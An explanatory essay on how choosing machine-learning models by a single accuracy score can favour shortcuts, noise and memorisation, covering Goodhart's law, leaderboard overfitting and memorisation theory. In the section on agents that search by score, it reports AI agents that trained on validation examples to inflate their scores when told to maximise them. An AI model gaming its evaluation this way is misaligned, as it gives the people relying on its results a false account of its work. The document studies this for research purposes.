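# How evaluation metrics shape model design: when a single accuracy score rewards memorisation over robustness

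## How models are chosen by their scores, and what may go wrong

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a machine-learning model's results on a set of examples into a number. The most common metric is accuracy, the share of examples the model gets right. For example, a program that correctly sorts 970 of 1,000 photographs into cats and non-cats has an accuracy of 97%. Developers usually build many versions of a model, score each and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers call this model selection.

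The choice of metric therefore affects which models reach users and, over the years, which kinds of model people build. Critics suspect that the effect is often harmful. They argue that a single accuracy score tends to favour models that have memorised their examples, or that rely on a trick that happens to work on those examples, over models that would keep working when conditions changed. This argument combines several claims, some of which are better supported than others.

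### Training, validation and test sets

A model learns from a training set, a collection of examples with the right answers attached. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those answers fairly well. A model could score highly on these examples just by memorising the answers, so developers evaluate it on other examples kept out of training. Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for engineering teams, divides these into two sets. Developers use the validation set (Ng's term is "dev set") to choose among candidate models, and the test set to judge the model they have chosen. They make no further choices based on the test result.

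Why a held-out score means anything is a matter of statistics, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out. Take a model f and n held-out examples, each an input x with its right answer y. Let ℓ be 0 when the model answers correctly and 1 when it does not. The error on the test is then

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and accuracy is one minus this. What developers want to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over everything the source of the data could produce. The test error is a fair estimate of the expected error if the test examples played no part in building the model, if they are independent draws from that one source, and if there are enough of them.

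Those conditions cover only new data from the same source, which researchers call in-distribution (ID) data. Data that differ systematically from the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), or shifted. Ng gives the example of a team that downloads pictures from websites, trains a cat detector on 70% of them and tests it on the other 30%. The detector does well on both sets but badly in a phone app, because users' photographs are blurrier, darker and lower in resolution than website pictures. The test score was a good estimate of performance on website pictures, but the team needed to know how the detector would perform on users' photographs.

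### Why developers want one number

A benchmark is a shared set of test examples with a fixed metric, which lets rival teams compare their models. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the modern form to DARPA, the US military's research agency. The AI researchers it funded had promised for years to solve problems such as translation and object recognition, but had not come close. The agency needed a way to tell whether they had made any progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which everyone worked on the same concrete problem with the same public data and was scored on held-out examples.

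A single score also lets a team compare models quickly. Ng observes that even experienced researchers usually try many dozens of ideas before something works, and that much of a system's progress comes from accumulating gains of 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice by using the app. With one score, a team can rank all its candidates at once, but with two it may be unable to choose. Suppose 95% of the pictures that classifier A labels as cats are cats, and A finds 90% of all the cats, while the figures for classifier B are 98% and 85%. Neither classifier is clearly better. *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide for benchmark designers from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, adds that researchers are much more likely to use a benchmark that produces a single number. It attributes the popularity of accuracy mainly to its clear floor and ceiling.

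### Four levels of selection

Scores select at four levels, from a single training run up to a whole field.

The lowest level of selection is between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. As training continues, the model fits its training examples more closely, but its performance on other examples often starts to fall after some point. Developers therefore score the checkpoints on the validation set and keep the best. Even *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of how language models handle data that differs from their training data, reports results for the checkpoint that scored highest on in-distribution (ID) data.

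The next things to choose are the training settings, such as how large a step the model takes at each update. Testing these used to be slow work for people. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described leaving an AI agent to do it for two days on a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training; the same changes made a larger model train 11% faster. The method needs a file the agent may edit, a time limit for each experiment, and a single metric that the agent can test objectively. Karpathy thinks agents could optimise any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. If so, agents will make more and more choices by metric, and fewer people will look at the candidates along the way.

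Developers also choose a network's architecture, or overall plan, by score. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes the custom of the 2010s in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Developers would test architectures on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and then scale up the promising ones to ImageNet, a much bigger photograph benchmark. An architecture that did poorly on CIFAR-10 might never be tested on ImageNet.

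At the top level, a whole field copies the winning models. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin and set off the deep-learning boom (*He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) argues that once a class of models wins recognition, it attracts more follow-up research and tuning, which improve its results further, and nobody learns what the same effort would have done for another design. Which model wins that early recognition can be rather arbitrary. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a benchmark that averages eight language tasks, and recomputed the average for every possible choice of four tasks. Six different models ranked first across those 70 choices.

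Models are mostly selected by their overall score on in-distribution test data. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, read 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision, medical imaging and language processing. They found that most papers used in-distribution test data and few broke their results down by group.

### Memorisation, shortcuts and robustness

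A model memorises an example if it gets that example right only because the example, or a near copy, was in its training data. A lookup table does nothing but memorise, because it stores every training question with its answer and responds to any question with the answer to the closest match. It should do badly on a test made of new questions, but *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) found that about 30% of the test questions in the datasets it examined overlapped with training questions. A program that only looked up similar training questions answered about 20% of the test questions correctly.

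A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that seems to recognise cows but has largely learned to recognise grass, since most photographs of cows have grass in them. The network fails when the cow is on a beach. Unlike memorisation, the grass rule works on new photographs from the same source, so it can pass a properly held-out in-distribution (ID) test that a lookup table would fail.

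Geirhos and colleagues show the difficulty with a toy problem, in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to use location. A rule based on shape would also have passed the first test, as would a rule that counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller. No test drawn from the same distribution as the training pictures, however large, could have distinguished the three rules.

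The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, identifying the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia reasonably well.

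Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up on shifted data and on rare groups of cases. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of distribution shift in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. In the first, the data come from places or sources that were absent from training, such as a new hospital. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) studied this kind of shift using pictures from twenty automatic wildlife cameras, and found that systems trained at a handful of locations recognised animals poorly at others. In the second, the groups stay the same but their proportions change, so a group that was rare in training may matter much more. Koh and colleagues tested a model that classified land use from satellite images. It was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although its training data included both.

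### A worked example

A change in the proportions of common and rare cases is enough to make the model with the higher accuracy the wrong choice. Suppose a developer has to choose between two models using a test set in which 95% of the cases are common and 5% are rare.

| | Common cases right | Rare cases right | Accuracy with 5% rare | Accuracy with 50% rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 40% | 96.05% | 69.5% |
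| Model B | 96% | 90% | 95.7% | 93% |

Model A gets 99% of common cases and 40% of rare ones right, while Model B gets 96% and 90%. On a test with 95% common cases and 5% rare ones, A's accuracy is 96.05% and B's is 95.7%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would keep A. In a test of 10,000 cases, A gets 285 more common cases right and B gets 250 more rare ones right, so A gets 35 more right overall. If the model is then used where half the cases are of the kind that was rare in the test, A's accuracy falls to 69.5% and B's to 93%.

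A ranked only narrowly above B on the original test. If r is the share of rare cases, A's accuracy is 99 − 59r and B's is 96 − 6r, in percentage points. The two are equal when r is 3/53, or about 5.7%, so B would have ranked first on a test set with 6% rare cases. B would also have ranked first on worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst, with 90% to A's 40%.

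In the example, A may simply have had too few rare cases to learn from, without having memorised anything or taken a shortcut. Accuracy weights each group by its share of the test, and that alone can hide a serious weakness.

### The argument

The critics' case against selection by a single score has four steps.

1. Selection follows the score: developers keep the designs that score highest.
2. Designs that memorise or take shortcuts score as well as other designs, or better.
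3. Such designs are less robust.
4. So selection by one score yields less robust models.

Hutchinson and colleagues write that benchmarks which encourage people to optimise narrowly for test accuracy can lead to models that rely on spurious signals, or shortcuts.

Step 1 closely describes what developers do in practice, though they sometimes overrule a score. Ng imagines a cat detector that is more accurate than its rival but occasionally lets a pornographic picture through. In that case, Ng advises the team to change the metric.

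Step 2 is contested. Held-out tests exist largely to catch memorisation, and they do when the test contains nothing from the training set. The words "or better" also matter. If shortcut designs tie with sounder ones, chance determines which is chosen (underspecification). Selecting by score favours the less robust model only if shortcut designs score higher (misspecification).

Step 3 is also contested. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021), a study of language-processing tests, found that models tended to score higher on test items that resembled training items. It concluded that one metric on a held-out set is not enough to infer that a model will generalise. But it also acknowledged that if the training data is large and varied enough, memorisation may not matter in practice.

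Broader evidence also counts against the conclusion. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that the ranking of models on ImageNet carries over well to many other datasets, although the accuracies do not. When researchers built a deliberately different dataset of the same size and retrained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order. Because each design was retrained on the new data, this result cannot show that a model already in use would still work well in an unfamiliar hospital. A finding cited in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* is more relevant to that question: language models that do better on in-distribution data are also likely to do better on shifted data. That pattern would be hard to explain if models like A usually scored highest. But a tendency across many models still allows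 exceptions among models with similar scores, and A beat B by about a third of a percentage point.

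## Why the highest score overstates the model that has it

The model with the highest score in a comparison is usually worse than its score suggests, even when the test is fair. A score depends on luck and on how well the model happens to suit that test, as well as on the quality the developer wants, so choosing the highest score favours models that benefited from all three.

### The parts of a score

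Write a model's score as

S = V + G + e

Here V is the value the developer wants, such as accuracy on the photographs that users will take. G is anything else about the model that raises its score on this test, such as a shortcut that works on the test pictures or a memorised test question. The last term, e, is sampling noise, the effect of which examples were chosen for the test by chance. The formula extends one in the blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which treats a measure as the true goal plus noise.

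The developer sees only S. Suppose the three terms vary from candidate to candidate and are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve. If a candidate scores d points above the average candidate, its value is above average by an expected

d × Cov(V, S) / Var(S)

where Var(S) measures how much the scores vary and Cov(V, S) how far value and score vary together.

If V, G and e are independent, with variances of 1, 4 and 0.25, then Cov(V, S) is 1 and Var(S) is 5.25. The best of 40 candidates can be expected to score about 5 points above average. A candidate with that lead has an expected V only 0.95 points above average, with about 3.8 points of the lead expected to come from G and 0.24 from noise. The developer still gains by choosing on the score, but the expected gain is only about a fifth of the lead.

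Now suppose V and G are negatively correlated, with a covariance of −1.5. This might happen if models that rely on a shortcut learn less about the features that work everywhere. Cov(V, S) becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and Var(S) becomes 5.25 − 3 = 2.25. A model with the same 5-point lead is now expected to have about 1.1 points less value than average, so the developer would do better to pick a candidate at random.

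Selection by score lowers the expected value only if Cov(V, G) is below −Var(V), which is −1 here, so a mild conflict between V and G is not enough. Winners' scores can be inflated without any conflict, as long as G or e varies. Evidence that their scores are inflated therefore does not show that the winners are worse models than the losers.

### Goodhart's law

These are examples of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four kinds.

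Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The essay describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. A developer who knew the variances could use the formula above to make this correction, which would discount a 5-point lead to 0.95.

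The extremal kind is harder to anticipate. It occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the other two kinds, people's actions break that relationship. The causal kind results from an action by whoever is using the measure, as might happen if a benchmark's organisers published its questions and these ended up in training data. The adversarial kind results from an action by someone with different goals, such as a company that wants the top place on a leaderboard for its advertising.

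Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution, so the formula above can be too optimistic about long searches. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on how often the gap between measure and goal is extreme. In what they call the weak form of the law, pushing the measure ever higher becomes useless for the goal, while in the strong form it harms the goal.

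A bug in the scoring code can produce such extreme gaps, and can cause a longer search to produce a worse model on average. If the independent terms stay as before but one candidate in 1,000 has a bug that adds 20 points to its score, a developer who tries 100 candidates will probably not encounter the bug, and can expect a winner about 1.0 points above average in value. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the bug, and a candidate with the bug will almost certainly win, whatever its value. The expected value of the winner then falls to about 0.6 points above average.

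### Selection on noise

Even when a test has no quirks or bugs, the highest score will overstate the accuracy of the model that has it. On 1,000 questions, the measured score of a model whose true accuracy is 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. The top scorer will get about 83% by luck, roughly 3 points above its true accuracy. A developer who picks that model gains nothing, since all 100 are equally good.

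The table shows how much the best of several equal models overstates its accuracy, in percentage points, if their true accuracy is 80%.

| Models compared | Test of 1,000 questions | Test of 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

Trying ten times as many models increases the overstatement only a little, while making the test ten times as long cuts it by two thirds. Real models' errors are also correlated, because most models get the same hard questions wrong. If the sampling errors had a correlation of 0.75, the highest score among 100 models would be only about 1.6 points too high on the shorter test.

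Noise can still determine which of two closely matched models scores higher. In the earlier example with common and rare cases, model A beat model B by 35 cases in 10,000. The two models must have disagreed on at least 535 cases, so the standard error of A's lead is at least 23 cases. B would come first in about one in 15 fresh tests of the same size, or more often if the models disagreed on more than 535 cases.

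### Adaptive overfitting and the Ladder

The discussion so far has assumed that the candidates existed before anyone saw a score. In practice, developers look at one score and build the next candidate in response, so information about the test examples gradually leaks into the models. Researchers call it adaptive overfitting when gains from using a test repeatedly do not carry over to new data of the same kind.

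In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show that someone can climb a leaderboard without building a model. In contests like those on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, participants submit lists of answers, and a public leaderboard shows how each list scores on part of the test. In Blum and Hardt's attack, a participant submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers. About half score above 50% by luck. The participant keeps those lists and, for each question, submits the most common answer among them.

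Each list kept is right slightly more often than chance on the leaderboard's questions, and the majority vote adds up these advantages. With 4,000 questions on the leaderboard, 400 random lists should be enough to reach an apparent accuracy of about 57%. On any other questions, the final list does no better than a coin toss. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 leaderboard answers and 8,000 others, and found that the leaderboard score was strongly biased.

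Their remedy, the Ladder, tells participants less:

1. Compare each new submission with the participant's best score so far.
2. If it is better by more than a set margin, show the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

Participants therefore learn almost nothing from a submission that is not a clear improvement, and clear improvements become rare. Among 1,000 random lists, on average only seven or eight beat all the earlier ones, even when no minimum margin is required, so few lists are left to combine in a majority vote.

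Blum and Hardt prove that with n test examples and k submissions, the error of the Ladder's best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error on the order of √(k/n). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but, on a test of 4,000 examples, raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13%.

Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, using 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. It ranked them almost exactly as Kaggle had. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the test shows that the Ladder does not distort a leaderboard when there is little to correct. When they compared the public leaderboard's top ten submissions on separate data, only two differed significantly from the leader, so most of the order within the top ten could have been luck.

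*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) finds a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable, but calculates that the test data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

Blum and Hardt suggest that their algorithm, the Ladder, may also explain why reusing a test set sometimes does little harm. Researchers who use the test set only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

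### What the retests found

If adaptive overfitting is a serious problem in practice, it should appear on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, because researchers tuned their models on the same test images for most of a decade. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and labelling instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new images.

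| Model | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet, the 2012 winner | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The pattern of the drops does not fit overfitting. If overfitting were the cause, later models should have dropped most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning, and gains on the old test should have shrunk on the new one. Instead, each extra point on the original CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new test, and each extra point on the original ImageNet test with about 1.1. The order of the models hardly changed.

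Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correct labels, that differed in the average share of crowd workers who had selected each image as showing the labelled object. On the version with the lowest average share, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower on the middle version and 2.1 points higher on the version with the highest share. The table shows the version with the lowest share because it matched the original test most closely.

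They also offer a simple model of how harder images would affect accuracy. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. If every image becomes harder by the same amount, a mediocre classifier loses more accuracy than an excellent one, because the excellent one's skill far exceeds the difficulty of most images.

This fits the CIFAR-10 figures closely. Measured on a bell curve, an increase in difficulty of about 0.45 standard deviations lowers the best model's accuracy from 98.4% to 95.5% and the older method's from 85.6% to 73.1%. So the slope of 1.7 doesn't prove that better models are more robust, but it makes it unlikely that they overfitted more than weaker ones. For ImageNet, the increase is 0.36 standard deviations for the best model and 0.31 for AlexNet, a difference too small to mean much.

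The retest has two limits. Recht and colleagues point out that it would not reveal tuning that had inflated every model's score by about the same amount. It also cannot expose shortcuts, which belong to G, because the new pictures came from the same sources as the old ones. The result is therefore good evidence only that researchers had not mainly been selecting noise (e).

Kaggle allows a broader check because its contests have a public leaderboard, which participants consult during the contest, and a private one, computed on separate examples, which decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in 120 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, likewise found that public and private scores generally move in parallel,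 though both can vary considerably.

*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on particle-physics data from the search for the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard came eighth in the final ranking. The team said it had "played" the leaderboard, adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

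### Why repeated use has done so little harm

Quanta Magazine reports that Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers have suggested several reasons why the mistake has not done more harm, besides the possibility that people behave like the Ladder.

One reason a test set can withstand repeated use is that the models tested on it resemble each other. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers make highly similar predictions, and showed in theory and experiment that this lets a test set last longer. If all the candidates get mostly the same images right, few differences in their scores are due to luck. Models can still improve, because two that are 85% similar can differ by as much as 15 points in accuracy. Mania and colleagues also note that higher accuracy allows more reuse, so overfitting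 may become harder as models improve. They could not say why the models are so similar, or whether the same is true outside image classification.

Recht and colleagues make a related suggestion. A neural network could in principle take an enormous number of forms, but researchers only test the networks that a few standard methods produce from the same training data. That set may be small enough for a test of ordinary size to score them all fairly.

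Ordinary tuning can still overfit to the validation set. A large reanalysis of how developers choose training settings found that this is common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings do worse on new data than the defaults would have. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) cite the reanalysis in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, alongside the more reassuring results.

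### Private variants and many rankings at once

The ImageNet and Kaggle results come from tests that judged every team on a single score, under roughly the same rules. Leaderboards for commercial language models can use more than one score, and the teams can work under different rules.

On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) criticised the site for letting some companies test several private variants of a model and publish only the best result. Each extra variant gives a company another chance of getting a high rating by luck. If a rating had a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten equally good variants would be rated about 15 points too high on average. A rival that entered a single model would have no such advantage.

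New votes on the chosen variant would correct for luck but not for differences in G, for example if a company had picked the variant whose style most flattered voters. Singh and colleagues believe that some of the site's problems emerged as design choices and concessions to large providers accumulated, and that its organisers could reasonably fix them.

Language models are also scored on many tasks, and users care about different ones. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this variety weakens the protection the Ladder offers. With a single score, developers learn something only when they set a new record. If users can weight the tasks as they like, a model with an unremarkable average score may be the best under some weighting, so many more submissions count as records.

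For a fixed number of tasks, the number of test examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. But once the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of log k, it grows with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

Allouah and Duchi tried a version of Blum and Hardt's attack on four language-model benchmarks. Their attacker took two real models and submitted thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigned every question to one of the two models. The attacker then combined the most promising routers by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new record averages, the final router came first on the test, but not on held-out questions, in 48.5% of trials. The rate rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard showed task-by-task results for every router except those that an earlier submission had matched or beaten on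 all tasks.

The difference varied a lot between benchmarks. On HELM Lite, the rates were 0.8% and 99.2%. These were deliberate attacks, with as many as 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi don't establish how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Still, their result means that ImageNet's good record is weaker evidence about benchmarks with many tasks than it may seem.

### AI agents that search by score

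An AI agent can run hundreds of experiments in a weekend, as Karpathy's did, and use the scores to choose what to try next. This seems likely to cause overfitting, as it did in one recent experiment.

In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten a benchmark of 107 computer tasks to 32 while still predicting how a model would score on the full set. They gave a coding agent the results of six models and let it develop methods for choosing the tasks and making the prediction. They scored each method by fitting it to five of the models and measuring its error on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. Over 34 methods, this validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error went from 3.90 points to 4.00.

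Almost none of the apparent progress was therefore real. The agent could choose 32 tasks from 107 in more than 10²⁷ ways, but it had only six models to check its choices against. One held-out model is too few to tell whether the search made the predictions slightly worse, but the result on that model gives no sign that they improved.

Some searches disappoint for other reasons. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that enter past Kaggle contests. Earlier work had found that choosing such agents' final entries by test score rather than validation score would raise the share of attempts that win medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, since choosing by test score also selects for luck on the test. But the earlier agents also got worse the longer they searched, which suggested that they were overfitting.

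Hambardzumyan and colleagues first let their agents split the data and report their own validation scores, as earlier systems had done. On average, the agents placed at the 56.8th percentile of the human leaderboards after 24 hours and at the 56.3rd after 72. The researchers then fixed the split, hid the validation answers and computed the scores outside the agents' reach. With this change, the agents reached the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72.

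The researchers had also set aside separate examples for choosing the final entry, but choosing by the same scores that had guided the search worked almost as well, and the results still improved with time. If the agents had been overfitting the examples behind those scores, the results should have got worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation, explains the earlier decline. Agents that make their own splits can score well because of a lucky split, and in one case a bug produced perfect validation scores and ruined the rest of the search. The researchers add that overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

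Bertran and colleagues devised a more direct test based on compression. A model that owes its score to chance features of the validation set should be hard to describe briefly, because the description would have to record those features. They let one agent search for good models using validation scores. A second agent summarised the winning approach in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent tried to build an equally good model from only this summary and the training data. Across eight datasets, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's performance, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

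Bertran and colleagues also tried giving the searching agent only one bit of feedback per attempt: whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On held-out data, this agent did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. Feedback this sparse makes it possible to count everything the agent could have learned. With 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers, so the search could have produced at most 14 million models by its seventh improvement. The possible error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. With 5,000 validation examples, the seventh model's validation accuracy should be within 4.7 points of its true accuracy, at 95% confidence. The gaps they observed were at most 1.9 points.

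The guarantee for the short summaries is much weaker. With 100,000 possible tokens, the same kind of calculation allows an error of about 20 points for a 32-token summary. The guarantee also covers only the rebuilt model, so the evidence that the original did not overfit comes from how closely the two models match.

To check that the compression test could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. The test, this time using summaries of up to 128 tokens, detected all 38 and wrongly flagged six of the other 64. These agents often trained on the validation examples, so the experiment does not show how well the test would detect subtler overfitting that arises from validation scores alone.

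Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, give another reason to think that agents' gains are often real. They compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, showed them only validation scores, and ran one final test on each agent's best version. The simplest agent, which kept any change that raised the validation score, improved the final test result by an average of 0.192, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the metric. The most elaborate agent improved it by 0.193. Zou and colleagues counted any result below the starting point as zero, which inflates these averages a little, but if the simplest agent had mostly selected noise, it would hardly have come so close to the top.

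Agents may overfit more than human researchers because they try more candidates, and because nobody may be checking when a candidate gets an implausibly good score. A person who saw a perfect validation result would probably suspect a bug. Agents may also take a badly worded goal literally. The agents that trained on validation data were told to maximise the score, whereas in the ordinary experiments Bertran and colleagues told them to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them.

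On the other hand, agents tend to combine familiar methods that another agent can reproduce from a short description, which limits how closely their models can fit the chance features of one test. Developers can also control what an agent sees and erase its memory between runs, which they can't do with researchers who have read about the same benchmark for ten years. The amount of validation data probably matters more than whether agents or people do the searching. The agent that failed in cua-speedrun had six models to learn from, while the agents in the compression experiments had at least 5,000 validation examples.

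## When accuracy rewards memorising the training data

The neural networks that score highest on held-out tests memorise a great deal, even though these tests are meant to catch memorisation. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) reports that these networks typically get 95–100% of their training examples right, even where they get only 50–80% of test examples right. Feldman argues that for many kinds of data, the most accurate learner has to memorise, although many people think of memorisation as the opposite of learning something general.

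### Measuring memorisation

Feldman's score for a training example i compares how often a model gets it right when the training set included it and when the training set left it out:

mem(i) = Pr[right on i, trained with i] − Pr[right on i, trained without i]

These are probabilities because training involves random choices, such as a network's starting values. Suppose a network labels a typical photograph of a cat correctly 99% of the time after training on it, and 96% of the time otherwise. The score is the difference, 0.03, so the network has hardly memorised the photograph. If someone has labelled a cat "dog" by mistake, the network might give that label 99% of the time after training on the photograph and 2% of the time otherwise, for a score of 0.97. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when its score is above a fixed level such as 0.5.

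The average memorisation score over a training set equals, in expectation, accuracy on training examples minus accuracy on new ones. A network that gets every training example right but only 70% of test examples must therefore have an average memorisation score of about 0.3.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman's argument starts from the variety within a class. Pictures of birds, for example, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings.

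1. A few of these subtypes are common and a great many are rare. Researchers call the rare ones the long tail.
2. A training set therefore contains many subtypes exactly once.
3. For some of these one-off examples, nothing else in the training set reveals the right answer, so a model can get them right only by memorising them.
4. Models tend to give similar answers to similar inputs, so memorising a one-off example also helps with new examples of its subtype.
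5. Some one-off examples belong to subtypes that will turn up again in the test, while others are oddities that almost never recur. A learner that has seen each only once cannot tell them apart, so it has to memorise them all to benefit from the useful ones.

Nothing here requires the model to have seen the test questions. Feldman expresses the cost of not memorising as a lower bound:

error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

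τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is a subtype's frequency and n is the number of training examples. The chance that a subtype appears exactly once in the training data is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average frequency of the subtypes that appear only once.

In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 training examples. The subtype frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subtype is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are then the only one of their subtype. Each of these 8,500 subtypes makes up on average 0.47/50,000 of new data, so together they make up about 8%. If there are ten classes and a learner guesses at random on new examples of these subtypes, it gets nine tenths of them wrong. This adds about 7 percentage points to an error rate that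 would be about 15% for the best possible learner.

A model that doesn't memorise one-off examples loses almost no accuracy if their subtypes are all so rare that they practically never recur. When some labels are wrong, memorising a one-off example still helps if its label is more likely to be right than any other. But if someone has mislabelled a picture of a common subtype, other pictures of that subtype show the right label, and memorising the mistake can do harm.

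Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, found that in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, fitting the wrong labels lowered accuracy on correctly labelled test images. A clean test set therefore penalised memorisation. They also devised a method for developers without a clean test set, which selects models that fit the training data well but are slow to fit random labels. The selected models averaged 76.2% test accuracy, against 77.9% for models chosen with knowledge of which training labels were wrong.

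### Evidence from image datasets

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the long-tail theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by measuring memorisation on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70% of the examples. For each example, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. They used this method because retraining a network without each example in turn would have taken millions of runs.

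About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised examples were therefore more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled.

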